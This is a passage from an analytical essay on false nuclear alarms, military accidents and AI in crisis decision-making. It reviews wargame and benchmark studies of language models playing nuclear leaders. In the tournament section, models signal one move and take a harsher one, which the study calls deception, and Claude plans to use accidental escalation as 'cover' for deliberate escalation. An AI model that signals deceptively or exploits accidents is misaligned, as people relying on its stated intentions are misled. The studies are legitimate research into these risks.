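On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and three other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. The data came from a training scenario that had got into the live warning computer. Officers called a threat assessment conference, about ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Within about six minutes NORAD had checked with the satellites and radars that should have seen such an attack, and they had seen nothing. (Barrett and colleagues,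 in their model of unresolved alarms, took 3.5 minutes as typical.)

The best-known story about this alarm probably belongs to a second false alarm, on the night of 3 June 1980, if it happened as Robert Gates, a former CIA director, describes in his memoirs. Gates writes that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning about 2,200 incoming missiles, and was about to telephone the president when another call told him it was a mistake. The 1979 alarm came in the middle of the morning, Washington time. In the 1980 alarm, a faulty chip put twos on the screens where there should have been zeros. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and the command centres' displays disagreed. They did not call the next level of conference, which would have brought in the president, on either occasion. The 1979 alarm still worried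 Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, because he thought such alarms were fairly common and officials had become complacent about them.

Soon after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The watch officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

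Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system was new, and as an engineer who had helped write its instructions, he did not trust it much. The operators watching the satellite's pictures couldn't see a rocket plume. Ground radar showed nothing either, but that was weak evidence, because real missiles would not have risen over its horizon for several more minutes. He said afterwards that he had been only about half sure that he was right.

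His first reason was stronger than that suggests. If, for example, the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 100, an alarm should raise the probability of an attack to about 9 percent. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the probability falls to about 0.2 percent.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly triggering nuclear war, and thinks war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the system. That may be too strong, because Petrov couldn't launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to believe it too, and within minutes their radar data should have contradicted the satellite warning. Russia's mission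 to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither superpower would have launched on data from a single system, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Most of what is known about that night comes from Petrov and his commanding general, Yuri Votintsev, who spoke about it publicly only in the 1990s. Petrov spared the Soviet leaders a frightening quarter of an hour, but nobody knows how likely they were to have ordered a launch in that time.

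### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655. The captain, Will Rogers, had known for 3 minutes and 40 seconds that the aircraft might be a threat.

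Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, compared what the crew had said with the ship's computer records, which showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told Rogers that it was descending and speeding up. One reported the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter, probably because he had left his equipment trained on the airfield and picked up a military plane on the ground. Another officer said it might be a commercial flight. Fogarty concluded that people under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected, much as Jervis thought governments do over months.

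A second American ship, the frigate *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft, and her captain didn't think it was a threat. He didn't press the point before Rogers fired. The Americans had warned the airliner by radio, but mostly on a military frequency that it couldn't receive.

Rogers had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate *Stark* had let an Iraqi jet come close in the Persian Gulf without firing on it, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors.

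The shooting didn't lead to a wider war. Many Iranians, including some of their leaders, found it hard to believe that such an advanced ship had made such a mistake, and took the shooting as a sign that the United States was about to fully join Iraq's war against them. Two weeks later Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution that it had resisted for a year. Battlefield defeats probably mattered more, but Iran's misreading of the accident may have helped push its government towards ending the war.

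### Tehran, 8 January 2020

According to the International Crisis Group, the United States and Iran came to the brink of war for the third time since June 2019 in the days after the killing of Qasem Soleimani, and they had no effective channel of communication. They did, however, have a fax machine in a sealed room at the Swiss embassy in Tehran. Within hours of ordering the killing, the White House used it to warn Iran against escalating, according to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal. The Swiss ambassador delivered the message by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif.

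Iran planned a limited retaliation. Shortly after midnight on 8 January, it told Iraq's prime minister that an attack was imminent and would hit only places in Iraq where American troops were based. It then fired 22 ballistic missiles at two bases and killed nobody. Afterward, Iran said in a fax sent through the Swiss embassy that its retaliation would end there, according to a New York Times account in Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*. Zarif tweeted that Iran had "concluded proportionate measures" and did not want war. Trump tweeted "All is well!" 13 minutes later, according to TheBlaze's *Iran's foreign minister tweets about attack on US forces in Iraq*.

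DW's live log, *Iran attacks US targets in Iraq* (2020), has a 06:21 Tehran time entry for Trump's tweet. He must have posted it by then, so Zarif must have posted his by about 06:08. The other times below come from Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a government team with access to classified intelligence.

| Tehran time | Event |
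|---|---|
| About 00:00 | A mobile missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards arrives west of Tehran |
| About 02:00 | Iran fires its missiles at the bases in Iraq |
| 03:40 | The American aviation regulator bans US airlines from Tehran's airspace |
| About 04:00 | Iran's military takes over approval of engine starts at Tehran's main airport |
| 05:00 to 05:39 | Four airliners take off |
| 05:55 | Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Ukraine, gets clearance to start its engines |
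| By about 06:08 | Zarif tweets that Iran has finished |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off with 176 people on board |
| 06:13:56 | The missile unit's operator detects it |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it to his coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | He fires a missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes |
| 06:15:09 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes, killing everyone on board |
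| By 06:21 | Trump tweets "All is well!" |

Iran had over four hours after its own attack to keep airliners away from its missile crews, but it left the airspace over Tehran open because its military judged the risk of misidentifying an airliner there to be low. The only safeguard that applied to Flight 752 was military approval of its departure, so somebody in the armed forces knew about the flight nineteen minutes before the first launch. The Canadian team could not find out whether that information reached the missile unit. The American regulator had warned of possible misidentification two and a half hours before take-off, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list.

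Eight airliners had left the airport safely since the attack on the bases, which may have given false reassurance. At the 95 percent confidence level, eight safe departures are consistent with a risk as high as 31 percent for each flight.

### Forty-three seconds

The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) describes four errors in a row and says that the aircraft would have been safe if any one of them had not happened. The air defence crew had not aligned their system with north after moving the vehicle. The operator's message to the coordination centre didn't get through. He decided that the target was a threat and fired without an order.

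The first error shifted every bearing on his screen by 107 degrees (Iran later corrected this figure to 105). The airliner was south-east of him, in the direction of the airport, and flying north-west, but it appeared to be west-south-west of him and heading for Tehran. He therefore lost his best clue to what it was, since an object coming from the direction of a busy airport is nearly always an airliner.

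The misalignment did not affect the height or speed readings, and a climbing airliner should not look like a cruise missile. But experts told the Canadian team that screens of this kind usually show an unidentified object only as an icon. The Russian equipment for querying transponders may also be incompatible with those on airliners. These vehicles can have a camera, which might have shown the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark, but nobody outside Iran knows whether the crew used one.

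The operator spent 23 seconds on the target before he tried to report it and another 20 waiting for an answer. Under Iran's rules, an operator who could not reach the centre was not allowed to fire, but he apparently took the silence to mean that the decision was his. His last chance to prevent a hit came after he fired, during the 17 seconds the first missile took to arrive. The vehicle's radar guides the missile in flight, and the experts thought an operator could probably prevent a hit by cutting the guidance at any point before impact.

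If a real cruise missile would have killed twenty people, shooting down an airliner with 176 on board would have been so much worse that the operator should have fired only if he was at least 90 percent sure the target was a missile. He may never have made that comparison, because he may not have thought of an airliner. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the general in charge of the Guards' missile forces, said the defence network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night. Crews like this one also know that an attacker usually tries to destroy them first.

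Iran and Canada disagree about how long the unit had been watching. Iran says the crew moved the vehicle 100 metres at 04:54, which caused the misalignment, and left the system on standby until 06:07. The Canadian team finds it hard to believe that a crew on the highest alert switched off its radar for over an hour. If Iran is right, Flight 752 may have been the first departing airliner the operator saw while the system was misaligned. But if the radar stayed on, four earlier airliners had also appeared to come from Iraq, and the operator did not fire at them, perhaps because his commanders identified them. The link to his commanders would then have protected those four, and Flight 752 took off when it was down or overloaded. The commanders would also have had several chances to notice that the bearings were wrong.

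Neither account is neutral. Iran's investigators worked under its transport ministry and treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. Canada lost 55 citizens, and readers cannot check its classified evidence. *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), from the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, lists what the board had asked Iran to explain, including why the airspace stayed open. According to The National, the board's chair, Kathy Fox, responded to Iran's findings by saying that Iran had provided no evidence for the misalignment. However, the Canadian team considers a misalignment likely. It found no sign that anyone planned the shooting, and nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without permission.

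### Could restraint have reached the crew?

Even with perfect communications, a cautious Iranian commander would have kept the batteries on alert for most of that day. Zarif had said only that Iran had finished its attack. He couldn't say whether the United States would counter-attack, which was what the missile unit was there to defend against. Trump's tweet came at most about seven minutes after the first launch, and it promised only a statement the next morning. He did not say that Iran appeared to be standing down until eight in the evening, Tehran time, almost fourteen hours after the operator fired.

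The way Iran got out of the crisis also helped to cause the accident. Its leaders could stop once they had visibly retaliated against the Americans, but retaliating meant that they had to expect a counter-attack, so they put missile crews near an international airport on the highest alert. Leaders can therefore end a crisis between themselves while their own precautions still risk causing a disaster.

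This supports the third premise to some extent. The two governments exchanged signals over minutes and hours, while the operator detected, judged and fired in less than one minute. No message between capitals could have helped him in that time. But the most promising remedy was a slow one, which was to close the airspace at two in the morning.

The shootdown did not restart the fighting. According to the border-control count, 146 of the dead had travelled on Iranian documents and none on American ones. Iran denied responsibility for three days, and by then both governments had publicly backed away from further fighting. If the operator had hit an American military aircraft instead, Trump would have found it much harder to keep saying that all was well.

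### A missile lands in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a supersonic cruise missile, which carried no live warhead. Pakistan's air force detected it as a fast object over India at 18:43 local time. The missile turned towards Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu seven minutes after it was detected, damaging some property but hurting nobody.

Pakistan did not retaliate. Its forces had prepared to fire a similar missile back, Bloomberg reported, but held off because something seemed wrong. A country is unlikely to start a war with a single missile, as Petrov had reasoned about five, and this one had not exploded. The ceasefire in Kashmir had also held for a year. Pakistan's leaders could wait because no second missile was coming.

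India knew at once what had happened, but it made the mistake harder to recognise by not using the military hotline to tell Pakistan. It admitted the launch publicly only two days later. Bloomberg's report is weak evidence for some commentators' claim that the two countries had narrowly avoided nuclear war, since preparing a strike falls well short of ordering one. But the same missile could have been far more dangerous on the night of 9 May 2025, when Pakistan was expecting Indian missiles and had little reason to think one of them was a mistake.

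### Why some errors were caught

Petrov was right to doubt his satellites, which is one objection to automating warning. But doubting the equipment would not have saved Iran Air 655, because the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data from the ship's computers. Rogers needed to doubt his crew or check the altitude himself.

A second source is more generally useful, if it is independent and answers in time. NORAD's officers could check radars and satellites that the training scenario had not affected. Six minutes was long enough because most of the missiles on their screens would have taken about half an hour to arrive. In Tehran the second source was the coordination centre, and the operator allowed it twenty seconds to reply. Rogers had several advisers, but they heard each other's reports in the same room, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

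The operator who shot down Flight 752 was under orders to wait and fired anyway. Rules like this probably fail most often when people think that obeying them will get them killed. Petrov and the officers at NORAD did not expect to die in the next minute, and their job was only to report an attack. Rogers and the operator in Tehran had weapons to fire and believed that something was coming at them or at what they were defending. Those differences may explain the outcomes as well as the amount of time they had does.

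The crew of the *Stark* gave an approaching jet the benefit of the doubt, as one would have wanted Rogers to do, and 37 of them died when it attacked. A navy that trains its captains to wait longer will shoot down fewer airliners but may lose more ships.

Five cases cannot show how often people catch such errors. They are famous because many people died or because nuclear weapons were involved, and nobody has counted the radar contacts that crews identify correctly every day. The sample may also leave out many errors that somebody caught quickly, since these leave no wreckage and often lead to no inquiry.

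## Machines in the decision cycle

The operator who shot down Flight 752 waited twenty seconds for his commanders to answer. Software in his place might have fired without waiting, and the other side's software might have fired back. Writers on military AI call the worst version of this a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that the fighting gets out of control before anyone can step in.

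### The flash war argument

The name comes from the stock market. In May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs reacted to each other in ways their owners had not expected. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share if its price moves too fast. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre, writing in Foreign Policy (2018), pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent.

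In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre argues that competition may push armed forces to hand decisions to machines, though he doesn't think they are eager to. He reasons that a side that keeps people in every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, once asked how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

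Speed alone does not make an exchange escalate, however. Suppose two automated systems answer every enemy action with one that is 10 percent stronger. After fifty replies, the fighting is 117 times as intense. If each reply is instead 10 percent weaker, the fighting falls to half a percent of its original intensity. Either process takes about two days at one reply an hour, and less than a minute at one reply a second. The rules people gave the systems determine whether the fighting grows or subsides, but at the faster pace people lose the chance to notice a bad rule and change it.

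A government can't predict whether fighting will grow from its own system's rule alone. If Arvia's system answers each attack 30 percent more strongly and Belden's answers 20 percent more weakly, each pair of replies multiplies the intensity by 1.04, and the fighting slowly grows. If Belden's answers 25 percent more weakly, the multiplier is 0.975 and the fighting dies down. To predict which will happen, Arvia's programmers would have to know Belden's rule to within a few percentage points, and Belden has good reason to keep it secret.

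The comparison between a flash war and a stock market flash crash is loose. A flash war would be worse in some respects. An exchange can halt all trading because it runs the market, but no one has that authority over both sides in a war. After the flash crash, most share prices recovered the same day and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, whereas much of the damage from a war could not be reversed. But a trading program can buy and sell thousands of times a minute without moving anything, while most weapons have to travel and run out of ammunition. The argument is most convincing for operations that take seconds, such as missile defence, electronic jamming and cyberattacks, and least convincing for an invasion.

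Some scholars doubt that war at this speed is coming. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that it is "just 10 years away, and it always will be". Enthusiasts have predicted autonomous weapons for over fifty years, and in that time armed forces have become more dependent on information systems, had more trouble coordinating, and fought longer and more frustrating wars. The joke has dated because AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but the point about organisations has held up better, since commanders and their staff can still spend days arguing about information that reached them in seconds.

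### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame between forces of people and autonomous systems in which the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the machines escalated in ways the humans did not expect and couldn't manage. Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might simply destroy each other without anybody caring, but she says the game changed once the fighting killed people.

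Among games with human players, RAND's gives the most direct support for the flash war argument, but it was a single exploratory game. RAND did not compare it with a slower version, and the outcome presumably depended on how the people running it thought such machines would behave. The game shows that informed people can find a plausible way for machine speed to lead to unwanted escalation, but it can't show how often that would happen in a real crisis.

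The players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. A commander who sets his weapons to fire by themselves leaves the enemy with the last clear chance to stop, like the army in Schelling's example that burns the bridge behind it. The enemy can see a burnt bridge, but a software setting is hard to see and quick to reverse. The enemy may not know about the setting or may not believe it, and the weapons will fire anyway. If both sides switch at once, each commits itself without knowing that the other has done the same, like Schelling's two bargainers whose letters cross in the post.

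Wong and her colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They inferred this rather than measuring it, but it is plausible. A system built to detect threats will report that Belden's guns are moving. Arvia's ministers needed an offer, a visit by a doctor and some idea of what Belden wanted before they could call that movement a withdrawal.

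Uncrewed weapons can also make it easier for governments to stop escalating. The RAND game became more heated when people died, and a government that has lost only a machine has less to avenge. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, describes two games run in 2023 with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, whose ally Orange State was in a dispute with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of how Purple's AI compared with Green's, and the other learned only that Purple had AI of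 unknown capability. Everything else was the same. Without telling the players, the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate in each of three rounds, from a crisis to a limited missile strike and then to attacks across the region.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how severe the responses were. Over 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy with sanctions. The groups also did not differ significantly in which part of Purple's forces they wanted to attack or in how likely they thought a nuclear response was.

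The two groups did differ in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI mostly chose limited strikes, and some said they were trying to preserve an off-ramp. Players who didn't know chose more aggressive but still non-nuclear attacks, and argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". The difference was statistically significant, but it was one of six comparisons. If knowledge of the AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test.

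I would not dismiss it for that reason, though.

The result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a government that doesn't know its opponent's rule can't tell whether an exchange will escalate or die down. It suggests that ignorance about the other side's machines may be more dangerous than the machines themselves.

In their discussions, some players wanted to attack the part of Purple's network that supports decisions, because this might slow the crisis down and give people a chance to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving worse advice. Both could be right, since an attack that slows an enemy's weapons can also make the enemy slower to recognise an offer.

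Players also suggested that an algorithm trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because war is rare. But how often it predicts war depends on which examples its designers choose. Horowitz points out that there is no large record of nuclear attacks for training a warning system, so designers would have to simulate them. They could make attacks as common in the training data as they liked, and a system trained on thousands of them might be much too likely to report an attack.

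CSIS treats its results as evidence against the claim that AI leads to inadvertent escalation. The results are weak evidence about speed, because both groups played at the same pace and neither faced a faster opponent. The script also had Purple escalate whatever the players offered, so no exit was available even if they looked for one.

### Speed that costs time and speed that buys it

Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability, because its use in nuclear forces is at an early stage. He sets out plausible arguments on both sides. One danger is that, long before a crisis, a government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may adopt launch-on-warning or give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. It would then have less time to find an exit in every later crisis, even those that turned out to be slow.

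The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an example of such a precaution. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. It would have treated silence as permission, as the operator in Tehran apparently did. But a system like this might also help leaders wait, since they would know that retaliation would follow even if they were dead.

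AI could also make nuclear forces easier to find. Drones and software might track the lorries that carry mobile missiles. A government that expected to lose its missiles would be tempted to fire them first. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in fifteen minutes.

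However, software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. In the false-alarm model described earlier, 40 percent of alarms that looked like a submarine attack lasted longer than the time leaders had to decide. One extra minute would cut this to 30 percent. But if the software also produced a third more false alarms, just as many would outlast the decision time as before.

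Horowitz expects the choice between these uses of AI to depend mainly on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy attack and could be used to retaliate. A government that is confident in these forces can wait and has little reason to trust a risky machine, but one that fears losing them may decide that a risky machine is better than none. If he is right, the danger is greatest among countries with small or vulnerable arsenals, and attempts to track an opponent's submarines could make it worse.

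This prediction comes from theory, and Russia does not fit it well. Russia has one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals, yet Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 that the country was developing an uncrewed underwater vehicle to carry nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that most countries will avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons if these reduce their control, but he calls Russia a large caveat to that argument.

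He also expects trust in the technology to change over time. People tend to rely on a new system too much at first and stop looking for its mistakes. Later they may trust it too little, even after it has improved. Both errors matter to a leader looking for an exit, because too much trust can turn a false alarm into an attack, and too little can lead a staff to ignore a correct report that the enemy is pulling back.

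### A tournament of language models

With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers can test machines directly instead of asking people to imagine them. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

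In each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models could choose from thirty actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored each action's escalation from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

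Eight of the thirty actions were concessions, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model ever made a concession, though models that were losing sometimes became less violent. The least aggressive action any model chose was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. In 95 percent of games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon.

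Signals were often a poor guide to actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, which included the first nuclear threats, it did more than it had announced 70 percent of the time. An opponent who learned to trust its signals in the early turns would therefore have been misled as the stakes rose. Payne calls this deception, although a model's choices can't show whether it had anything like an intention to deceive.

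GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, the median of its highest action was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines. If the six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, there would be a 3 percent chance that all six had deadlines.

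GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to recognise its willingness to escalate. In one twelve-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on the eleventh turn. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed it up, and Claude wrote that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Claude had interpreted an ambiguous retreat to fit its earlier assessment of its opponent, a mistake Jervis described.

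### What the tournament could measure

The models' refusal to concede is the most striking result about exits, but the scoring explains much of it. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Belden offered to return Arvia's prisoners in the hope of getting peace in exchange, but the game gave the models no way to make such a bargain.

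Payne did not tell the models what to maximise, but showed them the balance of territory every turn. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so judged by territory alone, no settlement was better for both sides than fighting on. It is therefore unclear whether the models missed an exit or had none to find. People might also have refused to concede under these rules. All the players were models, so the tournament can't show whether models are more stubborn than human leaders.

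The scoring was also odd in that, once either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, threatening to destroy cities could win more territory than an all-out conventional offensive. GPT-5.2's threat against Claude worked because of this scoring, whether or not Claude believed it.

The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate from the stories that came with them. The open-ended games were about alliances and the rise and decline of great powers. One scenario with a deadline told each side that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Another said that the enemy planned to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered". A model that escalates after reading this may be responding to the threat of annihilation rather than the deadline.

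Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks the deadline mattered, because each model's behaviour was otherwise fairly consistent across scenarios. He also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the deadline was not enforced, though that scenario is not among the open-ended games he lists. The obvious next experiment is to play each scenario with and without a deadline, changing nothing else.

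Even a clean result would be about deadlines rather than speed. The games limited the number of turns, but the models could take as long as they needed over each one. A turn also represented no fixed amount of time, so twelve turns could stand for twelve days or twelve minutes. On the last turn, a player also has no future retaliation to fear, and the students in Bologna tended to defect just before a fixed ending for much the same reason.

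Payne also added accidents to the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Under the game's rules, only the model that had the accident was told about it, so the fact that its opponent couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate attack is not a discovery about language models. It is also unsurprising that 86 percent of games included an accident. With a 10 percent chance each time, twenty nuclear-level actions would produce at least one accident 88 percent of the time.

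After an accidental escalation, the models were free to announce that it had been a mistake, as Wu and Axelrod's contrite players in effect did. Payne quotes several cases in which a model instead planned to exploit the accident. Claude wrote that an accidental escalation "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate one.

Accidents also became more serious as the models escalated, because a player who intends to stop just short of disaster has no room for error. Full nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical nuclear strikes in the other. In its written explanation, GPT-5.2 described the strikes as controlled and "strictly limited to military targets".

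Not every pair of models escalated like this. When GPT-5.2 played itself in an open-ended game, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted all forty turns, even though one side was slowly losing ground. When Claude played itself, the game ended in seven turns. Whether an exchange escalates or settles down evidently depends on the pairing, as it did with the replies in the Arvia and Belden example.

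Newer models have replaced the three Payne tested, as he expected, and 21 games is a small sample. His results are best read as a warning that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another.

### The same model in other tests

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models many more questions, but simpler ones. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. In the escalation scenarios, the model chose between no escalation and the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. The whole study produced about 380,000 responses.

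The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of escalation answers. They threatened to use them much more often, and the combined rate for threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. The rate also depended heavily on the country being advised, averaging 31 percent for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. The researchers caution that the variation between countries may not be bias, because some countries' real doctrines do rely more on nuclear threats.

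The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and in 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and two officials each ask it once, there is a 32 percent chance that only one of them will receive that recommendation. Neither will know that the model could have given different advice. A consistent model is not necessarily a safe one. Gemini was the most consistent, but it chose both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

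These questions tested a model's first response, without an opponent's reply. They also left out private messages, requests for more information and conditional offers, which governments usually use to get out of a crisis. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, the models' alternatives tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. These alternatives resemble the mixture of firmness and flexibility that Danilovic and Clare found in crises that ended peacefully.

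In a harsher test, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, presented nine models with the last round of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality, and said the leadership expected to win. In one version, the model's side was already far ahead and would win without launching.

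In that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs when the prompt was in English and in none when it was in Japanese. In a version where the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. A further experiment suggested that the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. With the prompt in English, the model launched in 37 percent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese and in 93 percent when he told it to reason in English. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

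GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its results are very different.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Crisis games with no deadline | At least once in 17 percent of games |
| Crisis games with a deadline | At least once in every game |
| Single questions with five options | Under 2 percent of answers |
| Board game in which launching always wins | 93 to 100 percent of runs |

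Some of the gap between 2 percent and 93 percent comes from counting single decisions in one study and whole games in another. A 2 percent chance of nuclear use per decision would produce at least one use in about a third of games lasting twenty turns, so the difference in counting can't explain the whole gap. The rules and the wording of the task seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model, so a government can't learn from a published score how its own system would behave in a crisis.

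Wording can also make a model less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried two simple changes that need no technical training. They adapted an earlier wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which eight simulated countries, all run by the same model, act over fourteen days. In the original study, all five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

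Elbaum and Panter first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. They then set the temperature back to 1 and asked the model to write private notes about ways to de-escalate before it chose its actions. This cut the score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent.

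They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, but their evidence for this is thin. They tested one small model, Mistral-7B, and even their best version escalated somewhat during the game. They also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every threat could have scored very well. A government would want to know whether the notes helped the model find acceptable settlements or only made it timid. An instruction of under fifty words is also easy to remove. In Touchent's experiment, telling Claude to reason in English was enough to raise its launch rate from 40 percent to 93 percent.

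### Advisers and targeting

None of these experiments gave a model control of real weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. A model could still affect a crisis by helping to write the list of options that a president reads. If it leaves out concessions, as Payne's players did in their choices, the president may never consider an open exit that she would have taken. A model could also give her an exit by drafting in ten minutes a face-saving offer that would have taken diplomats a day. Testing this would require teams of people and models to work through a simulated crisis that has an exit, with some teams under more time pressure than others.

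Armed forces have gone further with AI in tactical and operational decisions, where Elbaum and Panter describe its use as well under way. But choosing targets faster is different from deciding faster whether to fight, as the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 shows. By his advisers' account, Trump had already chosen war over waiting for a deal. Using a computer to list targets faster would not have changed what he thought of Iran's offer.

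Quick targeting can still shorten a negotiation. The attack went ahead about a month early to catch Iran's leaders at a meeting that Trump had learned of only five days before. Forces that needed two weeks to prepare would have missed that meeting, and the negotiators' technical experts might have met in Vienna as planned. The faster an armed force can act on such an opportunity, the less its opponent can count on having time to make a better offer.

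## Keeping an exit open and what it costs

Until a government attacks, it can still choose between fighting and settling. Economists worked out the value of keeping such a choice open in studies of roads and wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published a similar result the same year, about land that nobody could restore once a developer had built on it.

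### What waiting is worth

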